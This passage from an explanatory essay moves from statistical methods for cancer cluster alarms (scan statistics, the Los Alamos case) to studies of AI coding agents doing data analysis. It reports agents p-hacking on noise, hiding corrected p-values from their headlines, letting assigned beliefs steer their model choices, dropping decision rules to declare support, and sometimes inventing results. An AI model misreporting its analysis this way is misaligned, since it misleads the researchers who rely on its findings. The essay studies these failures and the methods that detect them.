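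The true number is lower, because cases come in whole numbers. In a tract that expects one case of each cancer, four cases have a p-value of 1.9%, which misses the 1% threshold, and five have a p-value of 0.37%. Significance therefore requires five cases, the real false-positive rate is 0.37%, and the share of tracts with at least one chance excess falls from 55% to about 25%. In a tract that expects half a case of each cancer, significance requires four cases, the real rate is 0.18%, and the share falls to 13%. Common cancers have larger counts, so their false-positive rates are closer to 1%, but most of the 80 cancers are rare.

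Dini's 2001 trade magazine column, *Clusters*, reports a lower estimate, also from Neutra. In any decade, 17% of the 29,000 towns or census tracts in the United States would have an excess of at least one of the 80 cancers, for a total of 4,930 chance clusters. The column does not explain the calculation, but 17% implies a false-positive rate of about 0.23% for each cancer, which a 1% threshold would give if counts were small. Neutra also noted that a neighbourhood's relative risk would often have to be above eight to reach significance. Four cases where half a case is expected is a relative risk of exactly eight.

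Pollution would rarely raise the rate that much. Gawande cites another of Neutra's calculations, that a carcinogen could cause a sevenfold increase in a cancer only if people received 70% of the maximum tolerated dose for a full year, or the equivalent. Chemotherapy patients and some workers have exposures about that high, but neighbourhoods almost never do. Any real effect in a neighbourhood is therefore likely to be smaller than the excesses that chance produces around it. In Dover Township, for example, the childhood cancer rate was 30% higher than expected. A single planned test needs about 75 expected cases to have an 80% chance of detecting an excess that size.

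Some excesses are too large to attribute to chance, even after a search of many places and cancers. In the Turkish village of Karain, 25 cases of mesothelioma occurred among fewer than 800 people, more than 7,000 times the expected rate. At the expected rate, the village would have had fewer than 0.004 cases, so chance could not plausibly account for 25, even after a Bonferroni correction for 2.3 million comparisons (80 cancers in 29,000 places). Scientists traced the cases to erionite, a mineral abundant in the local soil. Karain is the only residential cluster that Gawande credits with revealing a previously unrecognized carcinogen.

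### Boundaries drawn after the cases

These calculations assume that the tract boundaries existed before any cases occurred. Residents usually notice the cases first and then draw a boundary around them, which is the Texas sharpshooter error that Rothman described. In Gawande's town of Newton, Massachusetts, a woman whose son had cancer went door to door and found 42 cases within a few blocks of her home. To calculate how many cases to expect there, an investigator has to choose which blocks to include while already knowing where the cases are.

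Suppose a street expects one case and has four, which gives an SIR of 4 and a p-value of 0.019. If all four patients live in the same half of the street and an analyst counts only that half, the expected number falls to 0.5, the SIR rises to 8 and the p-value falls to 0.0018, although nobody else has become ill. People also tend to extend a cluster's borders to include additional cases as they discover them, as the National Cancer Institute warned in an older fact sheet.

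The boundary matters much less when a disease is very rare, as it was in the vinyl chloride cluster. Gawande gives the example of Haff disease, a form of muscle pain that people can get from eating certain fish. Six patients were enough for health authorities to identify it and trace four of the cases to one wholesaler.

Boundaries cause trouble even when the analyst has no particular cases in mind. Changing the size of the units on a map, or the position of their edges, can change the conclusion drawn from the same cases. Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem. Suppose one case is expected in each of six adjacent blocks, and the actual counts are 0, 1, 3, 3, 1 and 0. Pairing the blocks from the first one gives counts of 1, 6 and 1, so the middle pair has three times the expected two cases. Moving the boundaries by one block splits that peak between two pairs with four cases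 each, only twice the expected number.

| Division of the six blocks | Largest excess | P-value |
|---|---|---|
| Each block separately | 3 cases, 1 expected | 0.080 |
| Blocks 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6 | 6 cases, 2 expected | 0.017 |
| Block 1, blocks 2–3, blocks 4–5, block 6 | 4 cases, 2 expected | 0.14 |
| All six together | 8 cases, 6 expected | 0.26 |

Only one of these divisions produces a significant excess. If its dividing lines move along by one block, the cluster disappears.

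*Los Alamos Cancer Rate Study* (Athas and Key, 1993) gives a real example from Los Alamos County, New Mexico, home of the laboratory that developed the atomic bomb. Between 1980 and 1990, the county's rate of ovarian cancer was 80% above the state reference rate. The rate was more than double the reference rate in the town of Los Alamos and six times the reference rate in one of the town's census tracts, but slightly below it in White Rock, the county's other community. All of these figures are correct, and a newspaper could have written a different story from each.

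One remedy is to let the suspected exposure determine the boundary. Foster and colleagues suggest that an investigator might use the area served by a water system or reached by an incinerator's smoke, even if it crosses several counties. If the investigator defines this area before looking at the cases, it does not depend on where the patients live. But many alarms come without a suspected exposure, so investigators cannot draw the boundary this way.

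### The spatial scan statistic

The statistician Martin Kulldorff proposed another approach in 1997. His spatial scan statistic tests a very large number of boundaries, then calculates how extreme the best one would be if everyone had the same risk.

The analyst starts with a map of regions, each with a location, a number of cases and an expected number. *Gumbel based p-value approximations for spatial scan statistics* explains that the spatial scan statistic considers circles around every location, with radii from zero to a preset maximum. Each circle that contains a different set of cases is a window. A related method also searches over time, using windows that *Influence of Spatial Resolution on Space-Time Disease Cluster Detection* describes as cylinders, with a circle on the map as the base and a period as the height. A single search may evaluate thousands of overlapping cylinders.

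The software scores each window with a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the data fit a raised risk inside the window than an equal risk everywhere:

(c/E)^c × ((C − c)/(C − E))^(C − c)

Here c is the number of cases in the window, E is the number expected there, and C is the total number of cases on the map. The expected numbers for all the regions add up to C. A search for high rates ignores any window with fewer cases than expected, as *Clusters of Adolescent and Young Adult Thyroid Cancer in Florida Counties* does in its scan of Florida's 67 counties.

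The score lets investigators compare windows of different sizes. Suppose the region of 1,000 tracts has 1,000 cases. A single tract with five cases, where one is expected, scores about 58. A circle of ten neighbouring tracts with 22 cases, where ten are expected, scores about 226. The circle contains more cases and is stronger evidence of a raised risk, although its rate is only 2.2 times the expected rate, compared with five times for the single tract.

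The window with the highest score is the most likely cluster. An ordinary p-value for this window would be far too small, because the software picked it for being extreme. The software therefore generates random maps, typically 999, for comparison. On each one it scatters the same number of cases among the regions in proportion to each region's expected number of cases, searches the same windows and records the highest score. It then ranks the real map's highest score among all 1,000. The p-value is R/(S + 1), where R is the rank and S is the number of simulated maps, so a real map that ranks 40th out of 1,000 has a p-value of 0.04.

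This gives one valid p-value for the whole search, because every simulated map is searched in the same way as the real one. If the risk is equal everywhere, the real map is just another random map and is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 1,000. It will therefore land in the top 50 only 5% of the time, however many windows the search covers. A Bonferroni correction would be too strict, because overlapping windows share many cases and their scores are correlated. The simulated maps have the same overlaps, so the ranking accounts for them.

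A simplified scan that used only single tracts as windows would give the tract with five cases a p-value of about 0.97 instead of 0.0037, because 97% of random maps have at least one tract with five or more cases. A tract would need eight cases to be significant, because about 8% of random maps have a tract with seven or more. Like the Bonferroni correction, the scan loses a lot of power. If a local hazard quadrupled the risk in one tract, a test planned for that tract alone would detect it 57% of the time, and the scan would detect it about 5% of the time.

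*Space-time clustering of childhood central nervous system tumours in Yorkshire, UK* shows how large the correction can be. The scan found a cluster of five children, by place and date of birth, where 0.23 were expected, with a p-value of 0.014. If the place and period had been chosen in advance, the Poisson probability of five or more cases would be about 4 in a million. Allowing for the search made the p-value about 3,000 times larger, but it was still significant. Another scan, by place and date of diagnosis, also found a significant cluster. Each p-value corrects only for the search within its own scan, so anyone who runs several scans and reports the best result has to correct for that too. A Bonferroni correction for two scans would lower the threshold to 0.025, which the birth cluster still meets.

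### The Los Alamos alarm

In 1990, according to Gawande, a local artist learned of seven brain cancers in a small section of the Western Area, a neighbourhood of Los Alamos. The national laboratory had dumped millions of gallons of radioactive and toxic waste in the surrounding desert and kept no reliable record of what it dumped or where. By the summer of 1991 the residents' list had grown to include cases from the rest of the county, and the US Department of Energy paid the state health department to investigate.

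Athas and Key used the state's tumour registry, which listed 22 brain and nervous system cancers in the county between 1970 and 1990. The Western Area's census tract had three between 1980 and 1990. Gawande notes that some of the cancers on the residents' list had spread to the brain from other organs. The Western Area had the highest rate of the county's five tracts, but all five were above the state reference rate, and all but one had three cases or fewer.

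The size of the county's excess depended on the years and people that Athas and Key included. From 1980 to 1990 the brain cancer rate was 55% above the reference rate. From 1986 to 1990 it was 81% above, partly because 1987 had four cases, while the years on either side had at most two each. The reference population was non-Hispanic white New Mexicans, and when the researchers restricted the county's 1986 to 1990 figures to the same group, the excess fell to 43%. They could not rule out chance. They had planned to rely on significance tests but soon realized that with so few cases, a small or moderate excess was unlikely to reach significance.

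They also examined 22 other major cancers, and one of those results was much stronger. The county had 17 cases of thyroid cancer between 1986 and 1990, when the state reference rate predicted between four and five. The probability of 17 or more cases by chance is roughly 1 in 200,000. The study compared 23 cancers over as many as 17 overlapping five-year periods, or about 390 combinations, and a Bonferroni correction for all of them still gives a p-value of about 0.002.

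Better ultrasound equipment might have explained the rise by detecting small tumours that doctors would previously have missed. The chairman of the study's steering committee therefore reviewed the medical records for 15 of the 16 cases diagnosed since 1987. One had no pathological evidence of cancer, and doctors had found the other 14 by feeling a lump. The inquiry, which had begun with brain cancer, ended with a recommendation to consider studying the causes of thyroid cancer.

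Kulldorff, Athas, Key and two colleagues then applied the space-time scan to the brain cancer alarm in *Evaluating cluster alarms* (1998). They found that the excess in Los Alamos was not statistically significant, and recommended the method as a screening tool for deciding which alarms deserve further investigation. It suits such alarms because it accounts for the possibility that people elsewhere on the map, or in another year, could have raised the alarm instead, so nobody has to reconstruct how the residents came to notice the cases. It does not account for the possibility that people could have noticed a different cancer.

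*Brain Cancer Incidence in New Mexico*, from the scan statistics software SaTScan, provides the state's data for 1973 to 1991 so that anyone can repeat the analysis. Gómez-Rubio, Moraga and colleagues used these data in *DClusterm* to demonstrate a different program. They found a cluster in three counties centred on Los Alamos between 1986 and 1988, with about twice the risk found elsewhere. Its p-value was 0.000108, below their Bonferroni threshold of 0.000156.

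Their threshold was 0.05 divided by 320, which is the number of counties in the data (32) multiplied by the ten runs of consecutive years possible within the four years they searched, 1985 to 1988. That count leaves out the choice of how many neighbouring counties to include. It also leaves out the other 15 years of data, even though the late 1980s had prompted the alarm. A search of all 19 years has 190 possible runs, or 6,080 combinations with the 32 counties, and a Bonferroni correction for that many would raise the p-value from 0.000108 to about 0.66. This correction is too strict because the windows overlap, but it shows how much the result depends on the choice of years.

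The result also depended on the model. When Gómez-Rubio and colleagues added each county's distance from the laboratory as a variable, the cluster's p-value rose to 0.000213 and no longer met the threshold, even though distance had no significant effect. Their expected counts were adjusted for age and sex but not race, which had made a difference in the county study. They meant to demonstrate software rather than evaluate the alarm, but a reader who saw only their p-value would not know that the 1998 analysis of the same alarm had found nothing significant.

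### Scanning a tree of diagnoses

Researchers who monitor the safety of drugs and vaccines also face the modifiable areal unit problem, with diagnoses instead of neighbourhoods. They don't know in advance which side effects a new drug might have, and medical records contain thousands of diagnosis codes. Testing each code separately can miss a side effect that is spread across several related codes, with too few cases in each, while testing only broad groups can hide an effect confined to one code.

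The tree-based scan statistic searches a hierarchy, or tree, of diagnosis codes at every level of detail. Specific conditions are the leaves, groups of similar conditions are small branches, and whole organ systems are large ones. The analyst counts how often each condition occurs in people who took a drug and compares this with the number expected from a similar group who did not. TreeScan, a companion program to SaTScan, treats every leaf and branch as a window, scores each one with a likelihood ratio and keeps the highest score. It then simulates many datasets by scattering the same number of diagnoses at random over the leaves, in proportion to the expected numbers. It repeats the search on each simulated dataset and ranks the real highest score among the simulated ones.

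Suppose 500 diagnoses follow the use of a drug, and three related heart-rhythm disorders have 9, 8 and 9 cases where four of each are expected. The two disorders with nine cases score only about 10 each, which would be too low to stand out in a large tree. The branch that contains all three disorders has 26 cases where 12 are expected, and it scores about 550. The analyst did not need to suspect a heart-rhythm problem beforehand or decide how broadly to define it.

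The tree-based scan is the established method most like an AI analyst, but it counts every comparison, because the tree is fixed before the search starts. Like other corrections for multiple comparisons, it does not correct for confounding. If doctors tend to prescribe a drug to people who already have heart trouble, the heart branch may have a very small p-value even if the drug is harmless.

### Why the search needs fixed limits

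Both scans require the analyst to choose the search space in advance and keep to it, because each simulated dataset has to go through the same search as the real one. Suppose an analyst sees a suspicious group of cases just outside the largest circle, raises the maximum radius and runs the scan again. The new simulations will include the larger circles but won't account for the analyst changing the limit after seeing the map, so the new p-value will be too small.

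The same applies to choices made before the scan. In *Cluster detection methods applied to the Upper Cape Cod cancer data* (2005), Ozonoff, Webster and colleagues mapped breast cancer in part of Massachusetts under three assumptions about latency, the time between exposure and diagnosis. The assumption determines which of a woman's past addresses is relevant. Each assumption produced a different spatial pattern, and the researchers reported all three. An analyst who wanted to report only the strongest pattern could still calculate a valid p-value by also selecting the strongest of three in every simulation.

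The simulations can repeat a search of any size if someone can specify it, so a large search space is manageable, but they cannot include an assumption that an analyst tried and discarded without recording it. An AI analyst that invents each hypothesis after seeing the results of the last one does not start with a list of windows or branches.

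## Why AI analysts make more comparisons than they report

In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski simulated 100 people with five demographic characteristics and six behavioural measures, all random noise. He then asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whether the data held any interesting patterns. Within minutes, the agent reported that people with more education had fewer leisure activities each month (p = 0.019), and that people with no formal education had nearly 2.5 times as many as people with undergraduate degrees (p = 0.007).

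Kucharski asked whether the analysis was robust, given how many comparisons the agent had made. The agent counted about 25 tests, applied a Bonferroni correction that raised the p-value from 0.019 to 0.475, and withdrew the finding. It also said it had picked the two education groups because they were the most extreme. The withdrawal was right, because 25 independent tests of noise would produce at least one p-value of 0.019 or lower about 38% of the time. The agent had already run those tests when it wrote its first report, but that report gave neither the count nor a correction.

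In a fresh session with the same data, the agent reported different patterns. Women had about twice as many leisure activities as men (p = 0.0001). More screen time was associated with fewer steps among people aged 18 to 30, but more steps among those over 70. The agent offered an explanation for each pattern, suggesting for instance that older people who use screens more may be more engaged and capable in general.

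In the first session, the agent said it had searched all pairs of variables and group comparisons, and it reported 0.019 as the lowest p-value. The second session produced a p-value of 0.0001 from the same data, so either the sessions used different tests on the same variables or the first account of the search was wrong. Correcting for 25 tests would not have removed the later result, since 25 times 0.0001 is only 0.0025. A p-value that low is rare in pure noise unless the data violate the test's assumptions, and correcting for the number of tests does not solve that problem.

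### How often agents report effects that do not exist

Two sessions are too few to show how common this is. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, simulated 100 trials of an imaginary employment programme, each with 2,000 participants. The programme had no effect on any of the nine outcomes they measured at six and twelve months, such as earnings, debt and psychological distress. They asked each agent to give one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the team's next study, explain its choice, and discuss how exploratory the finding was.

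GPT-6-Luna, an OpenAI model, reported a p-value of 0.05 or less on 97 of the 99 datasets where its code ran without an error. The rate was 88% for GPT-6.1-Sol, 74% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 54% for Claude Opus 5.5. A single planned test would have produced a significant result in 5% of datasets. Testing all nine outcomes at both dates would produce at least one in about 60% of datasets if the 18 tests were independent, and in fewer here because the outcomes are correlated. Reaching Luna's rate of 98% takes about 76 independent tests, so Luna must have gone well beyond the list of outcomes by testing subgroups or alternative models.

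Simulated data can be unrealistic, so Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the exercise with data from three published economics experiments. They shuffled the real treatment among the participants or invented a new one, so that no effect was possible. Luna reported a significant result on 97% of 102 such datasets.

The agents often counted their tests. Sol, Sonnet and Opus corrected nearly all of their significant findings for multiple comparisons, and they reported a median of 312 to 378 tests. Luna corrected 58%. But no agent gave the corrected p-value as its headline result. Depending on the agent, the opening of the report included it for only 7 to 25% of the significant findings, and 31 to 85% of the openings gave no concrete reason for doubt. Someone who read only the opening would not learn that the agent had made hundreds of comparisons.

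The request for a compelling finding encouraged this, although people who commission analyses often want one too. Agents also don't always comply. Sonnet 5.5 had reported false findings in 74% of the simulated trials, but when the researchers asked it for the "most statistically compelling finding" in a classic dataset on the minimum wage, it refused, explaining that "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence".

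### Forking paths

An analyst can also inflate the false-positive rate with a single test. Suppose an agent plots the results of a trial separately for men and women, sees a larger difference among the women, and tests only the women. It would have tested the men if they had shown the larger difference. If the groups are the same size and the treatment does nothing, this procedure gives a significant result nearly 10% of the time, even though the agent ran only one test and reported it honestly. If the agent chose among five age groups instead, the rate would be about 23%.

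The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken called this problem the garden of forking paths. An analysis involves many defensible choices, such as how to measure an outcome, whom to exclude and which variables to control for. An analyst who makes these choices after looking at the data might have run a different test if the data had been different. Likewise, the resident who noticed five cases on a street might have noticed a different group if the cases had fallen elsewhere.

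People disagree even when they have the same data and the same question. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes a study in which 29 teams of researchers tested whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they do, and nine did not.

### Giving agents opposing beliefs

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, tested whether an analyst's beliefs can steer these choices. They picked four questions on which researchers disagree: the effect of immigration on public support for welfare, of coffee on health, of social media on teenagers' mental health, and of the balance between two groups of gut bacteria on body mass index. For each question they wrote two opposing personas, each a short paragraph stating a belief some researchers hold. On immigration and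 coffee, the personas disagreed about the direction of the effect, while on the other two questions one persona believed in an effect and the other was sceptical. They gave every agent the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously and told none to look for a particular result.

The agents were copies of Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6. In each run, an agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, using earlier results to decide what to try next. It then chose one of its 100 models for its final report. Twenty runs for each persona on each question produced 160 reports. Another agent repaired errors in the reports, and a reviewer based on GPT-5.4 checked a summary of each for serious mistakes. The reviewer passed 137 reports (86%), and the results come only from those.

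An earlier study had collected immigration analyses from 42 human teams whose views on immigration were known. Teams that favoured immigration tended to find that it raises support for welfare, and teams that opposed it tended to find that it lowers support. The two groups' average estimates of the effect of a one-point rise in the immigrant share of the population differed by 2.8 percentage points of welfare support. The gap among the AI agents was 2.0 points, 72% of the human gap. The gaps on the other three questions were also in the direction of the personas' beliefs.

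Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, which removed any real link with welfare attitudes. The personas still disagreed by 0.8 points, 40% of the gap in the real data. With no real link left, the agents' analytical choices must have created this disagreement.

The agents exaggerated the strength of the evidence more than the size of the effect. A z-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and values above about 2 or below about -2 are significant at the 0.05 level. According to the paper's text, the z-statistics of the two human camps differed by 0.6 and those of the two sets of agents by 5.7, although Gunsilius and colleagues read a gap of 4.2 from its supplementary figure.

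The 86% pass rate is weaker evidence of sound analysis than it seems. Miao and colleagues gave 40 of the reports to human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics, three to each report, and a majority passed 31 of them (78%). The human reviewers agreed with one another only modestly. The AI reviewer agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40 reports (70%), which is about what chance would produce if one reviewer passed 86% of reports and the other 78%. So the reviews do not show that anyone could reliably tell a good analysis from a bad one. The AI reviewer passed both personas' reports at similar rates, so neither persona's reports looked noticeably worse.

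### Bias in exploration and in selection

Because the agents logged all 100 models, Miao and colleagues could see when the two personas' results diverged. In the first round their average results were nearly identical. The gap widened over later rounds, which the researchers attributed to exploration, meaning that the agents had begun to try different kinds of models. They attributed the rest of the gap to selection, which they measured as the difference between the average model in the tenth round and the one the agent reported. Both contributed substantially on all four questions.

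Exploration went wrong when agents interpreted early results. Two agents with opposite views on immigration each fitted a simple regression and got a similar negative estimate. The anti-immigration agent took it as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and set out to control for them. This is a reasonable step, but only the agent whose view conflicted with the result saw a need for it.

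The measure of immigration mattered most. An analyst can use the stock of immigrants (the share of residents born abroad) or the flow (the number of people who arrive each year). Models that used stocks were much less likely to find a positive effect (odds ratio 0.11), and models that used flows were more likely to find one (odds ratio 5.3). The pro-immigration agents had 2.2 times the odds of using flows. Across all the choices that Miao and colleagues recorded, each persona tended to favour those that led to its preferred conclusion.

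A similar distinction applies to cluster alarms, though this parallel is an inference. A worried parent who goes door to door only near a suspected factory is exploring selectively. Drawing the cluster's boundary around the houses with cases is selection. Correcting for the number of houses visited would account for some of the selection, but not for the parent having looked only near the factory. Similarly, a Bonferroni correction for an agent's 100 models accounts for picking the best of them, but not for a belief that determined which 100 the agent fitted.

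### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose a measure called the m-value, short for "multiverse value". It is the probability that an analysis drawn at random from the defensible ones would give a result at least as extreme as the one reported. The m-value is based on other analyses of the same data, whereas a p-value is based on applying the same analysis to other data that might have occurred. This matters in cases like the six city blocks in the previous section, where only one way of dividing the blocks produced a significant excess.

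The formula for a reported result t is

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result ≤ t) and (share of analyses with a result ≥ t)

The factor of two makes the m-value two-sided, like most published p-values. If the reported analysis were drawn at random from the defensible ones, its m-value would be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

Nobody has a list of all the defensible analyses, so Miao and colleagues estimate the distribution by running many agents, a method they call Agentic Bootstrap. A language model writes personas for and against the claim, plus a neutral one. Each persona runs 20 times, and the researchers keep every model an agent fits, not only its final choice. Agents then repair and review all the models as before, and those that pass form the reference set. For the immigration question, 60 runs produced about 6,000 models, of which 4,392 passed,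 at a total cost of about $100.

Of those 4,392 models, 71% had a negative estimate. The middle 95% of the z-statistics ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so an analyst could have reported either a strongly significant negative effect or a significant positive one from the same data.

Miao and colleagues compared 897 analyses by the human teams with this set. If the human analyses were random draws from it, 5% would have m-values below 0.05, but 13.5% did. One anti-immigration team reported a z-statistic of −12.2, with an m-value of 0.03. Only about 66 of the 4,392 models gave a result that negative. Among statistically significant results, 40% of the human teams' had m-values below 0.05, compared with 17% of the agents'.

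The researchers consider this pattern consistent with substantial selective reporting by the human teams. It could also mean that the people tried methods the agents did not, since about 20% of the human analyses used types of model missing from the agents' set. When the researchers rebuilt the set with a different agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4, the new set gave almost the same ranking of the human results, though both agents could have missed the same methods.

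Gunsilius and colleagues object that the m-value depends on who is in the reference set. Adding an extremely anti-immigration persona would bring in more negative results and make a negative finding look ordinary, even with the same data and the same finding. An unusual analysis may also be the right one. In the Congress speeches described earlier, an analyst who controlled for which party held the majority would have looked like an outlier among analysts who did not. The m-value therefore indicates how much a result depends on the choice of analysis, but not whether the result is true.

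### Tests on other models

Bertran and colleagues ran a larger experiment with older models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3. They used the soccer data, a randomized trial of AI assistance for programmers, and US election surveys. Prompts ranged from a statement that the hypothesis was implausible to open encouragement to search for support. The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis differed between these extremes by 34 percentage points on the election surveys and 66 on the programming trial.

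That figure includes the effect of an explicit request for p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one is significant, and covers only the 3,303 of 4,946 runs that passed an AI auditor. The auditor rejected more than half of the runs with confirmation-seeking prompts, compared with under a quarter of the others, so it removed many of the most aggressive searches. In some early runs, the agents could not open the data files, and some of them invented results and reported them with confidence.

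*Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* (2026), by Asher, Malzahn and colleagues, covers 640 sessions with the two coding agents and reports smaller effects from ordinary prompts. According to Miao and colleagues' summary, explicit instructions from a user could make the agents inflate estimates, but a hint about the desired direction changed the results only modestly.

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) distinguish the design of an analysis (its measures, samples and models) from its verdict (the conclusion the analyst draws from the estimates). They gave the immigration question to Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 and to Codex with GPT 5.5, and ran each 20 times. Claude Code fitted an average of 53 statistical models per run, about 2.6 times as many as it had planned, while Codex fitted 18, roughly as planned. Human teams fitted 1.8 times as many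 models as they had registered, on average.

Telling the agents that the researcher was anti-immigration changed their methods but not their average estimates or their verdicts. Telling them to seek findings that supported the hypothesis raised the share of Claude Code's runs that declared it supported from 10% (2 runs) to 90% (18 runs). The agent mostly did this by omitting the rule for deciding what counts as support, such as a requirement that four of six estimates be negative and significant. Its estimates stayed about the same, so checking only the coefficients would not have revealed the problem.

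Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration experiment by Miao and colleagues with the same prompts on newer models. They first rebuilt the data, because the distributed file assigned some respondents to the wrong country. The original result held with Sonnet 4.6, as 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents found a significant negative effect and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents found a significant positive one. No agent using Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result in line with its persona.

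| Study | Models | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertran and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, two Qwen3 models | Prompts from sceptical to openly p-hacking | Support for the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 points |
| Miao and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 | Stated beliefs | Results followed the beliefs |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT 5.5 | Stated belief, then an instruction to find support | The belief did not change verdicts, but the instruction changed Claude's |
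| Gunsilius and colleagues, repeat of Miao | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 5.5, GPT-6-Luna | Stated beliefs | Results followed the beliefs only with Sonnet 4.6 |
| Gunsilius and colleagues, simulated trials | GPT-6-Luna, GPT-6.1-Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 | Nothing, with a request for a compelling finding | 54 to 98% of reports were significant, all of them false |

A stated belief seems to steer newer models much less, although the evidence comes mostly from one question about immigration. These models still select results for their statistical strength. In another test, Gunsilius and colleagues asked Luna to find the most compelling result for a pro-immigration think tank. The agent ran the same regression on six welfare questions, and all six estimates were negative. It reported the one about support for the unemployed (p = 0.0123) because that estimate was the clearest, even though the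 client would have wanted the opposite finding.

### What an agent's log can recover

Unlike a city's residents, an AI analyst can leave a record of every comparison it makes, and Miao and colleagues argue that such records make forking paths easier to audit. Gunsilius and colleagues used these records to study about 3,000 runs of Luna on the minimum-wage data. The economists David Card and Alan Krueger collected the data by surveying 410 fast-food restaurants before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. In nearly 98% of the runs, the agent did an exploratory analysis before writing any script. It could measure employment in four main ways, and it chose each measure at least twice as often when that measure gave the most significant result as when it did not.

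An AI agent's report may omit decisions that appear in its code. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) describes software that extracts each decision from the code and links it to the sentence in the report that mentions it, if there is one. Decisions that appear only in the code are called "silent". The software builds its list of choices from the analyses themselves, because a list written in advance can miss some. According to the paper, about a third of the 1,120 decisions that Bertran and colleagues recovered fell outside a fixed list. An outsider can check a report this way only if the developer releases the code and the logs, and Ding and colleagues found that most systems do not release their logs.

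Even a complete log leaves out the tests that an agent would have run if the data had been different. On the minimum-wage data, Sol counted 26 tests and corrected for them with the Holm method, a refinement of Bonferroni, which raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. But the count changed with the data. When the researchers shuffled which restaurants had the higher minimum wage and ran Sol 200 more times, it counted anywhere from 12 to 1,252 tests. On random subsets of the restaurants, 25 to 36% of its runs ended with an analysis that was not among the original 26. The 26 tests therefore did not cover everything Sol might have reported, even though correcting for them was enough to make a finding that may have been real no longer statistically significant.

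Each log also covers only one session. Kucharski's two sessions had separate logs, and neither would have shown that he asked twice. A researcher who reruns an agent until the answer is interesting, or rewrites the prompt after a disappointing result, makes comparisons that no single log contains.

### Rerunning the agent

The scan statistic repeats its search on simulated maps using a list of windows, but an AI analyst has no such list. Gunsilius and colleagues found that they could repeat the search by rerunning the agent. They restart it with the same prompt and no memory of the earlier run, give it different data, and see whether it chooses the same analysis.

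Luna analysed the minimum-wage data and reported that the increase had raised employment by about three workers per restaurant, with a p-value of 0.0252. The researchers drew thousands of random subsets of 150 restaurants and ran Luna's original code on each. They classed a subset as favourable if the p-value was 0.0252 or lower, and unfavourable otherwise. They then gave each subset to a fresh copy of the agent, which chose the original analysis in 143 of 1,135 favourable subsets (12.6%) and 133 of 1,850 unfavourable subsets (7.2%). If the agent had chosen its analysis without regard to the result, the two rates would have been about equal.

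The corrected p-value is

p × a ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

where p is the original p-value, a is the rate at which the agent chooses the analysis on favourable subsets, and b is the rate on unfavourable ones. If there were no real effect, favourable data would turn up with probability p. The formula gives the share of the occasions on which the agent reports this analysis that would come with a p-value this low. Here it is 0.0252 × 0.126 ÷ (0.0252 × 0.126 + 0.9748 × 0.072), or about 0.043. Allowing for the limited number of reruns, the upper bound is 0.052, so the evidence no longer clearly meets the 0.05 threshold. For the think-tank analysis, the same correction raised the p-value from 0.0123 to 0.030.

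In the simulated trials with no effects, the correction cut the share of significant findings from 98% to 5.1%. It also reduces power, as the corrections for cancer clusters do. When Gunsilius and colleagues added a real effect on employment that a single planned test would detect 79% of the time, the corrected test detected it in 50% of the datasets. With a larger effect, the single test's detection rate was 99% and the corrected test's was 88%.

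The method needs hundreds or thousands of runs for each finding, and the agent has to choose the same analysis often enough to estimate the rates. With the open-ended prompt, 19 of the 99 original analyses never came up again in 640 reruns, so their rates could not be estimated. The method also assumes that the researcher wrote the prompt without seeing the data. Even so, a health department has no comparable method for a cluster alarm, because it cannot return a town to its state before anyone fell ill and see which streets the residents notice when the cases occur elsewhere.

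### One health survey and many authors

Some searches are spread across many analysts, so no single log would show every comparison. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), which Miao and colleagues used for their coffee question, combines interviews, physical examinations and laboratory tests from a sample of Americans. The data are public and cover so many exposures and diseases that an author can pick one of each, test the link and write a paper. With 100 exposures and 20 diseases, there are 2,000 pairs to test, and about 100 would be significant at the 0.05 level if none of the links were real. An author who tests one pair may have nothing to correct for, but the authors as a group have tested every pair, and mostly the significant ones reach journals.

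In *Explosion of Formulaic Research Articles* (2025), Suchak, Aliu and colleagues counted 341 papers of this kind, each linking a single factor in NHANES to a health condition. An average of four appeared each year from 2014 to 2021, but 190 had appeared in 2024 by early October. Many of the papers used only some of the available survey years without a clear reason, which suggests their authors may have chosen the years after seeing the results. When Suchak and colleagues applied a false discovery rate correction to 28 of the papers on depression, only 13 of the associations remained significant.

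Suchak and colleagues link the growth to AI tools, which make it much faster to write the code and the text. The evidence is mainly that the steepest growth came after ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022. But their count does not identify which authors used AI, and other factors could also explain the growth, including software that makes the survey easier to download and companies that sell ready-made papers. AI probably contributed to the increase, but nobody has shown by how much.

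## Controlling false discoveries when hypotheses number in the thousands

Counting the tests helps only if the analyst uses the count to set a threshold. For a search of 2,000 hypotheses, the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.000025, which excludes almost every false finding but also many true ones. Losing those true findings makes sense when a single false positive would do serious harm. A researcher looking for leads can usually accept a few bad ones if most are good, and procedures that control the false discovery rate (FDR) suit this purpose. Statisticians and epidemiologists disagree, however, about whether to correct exploratory searches at all.

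### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

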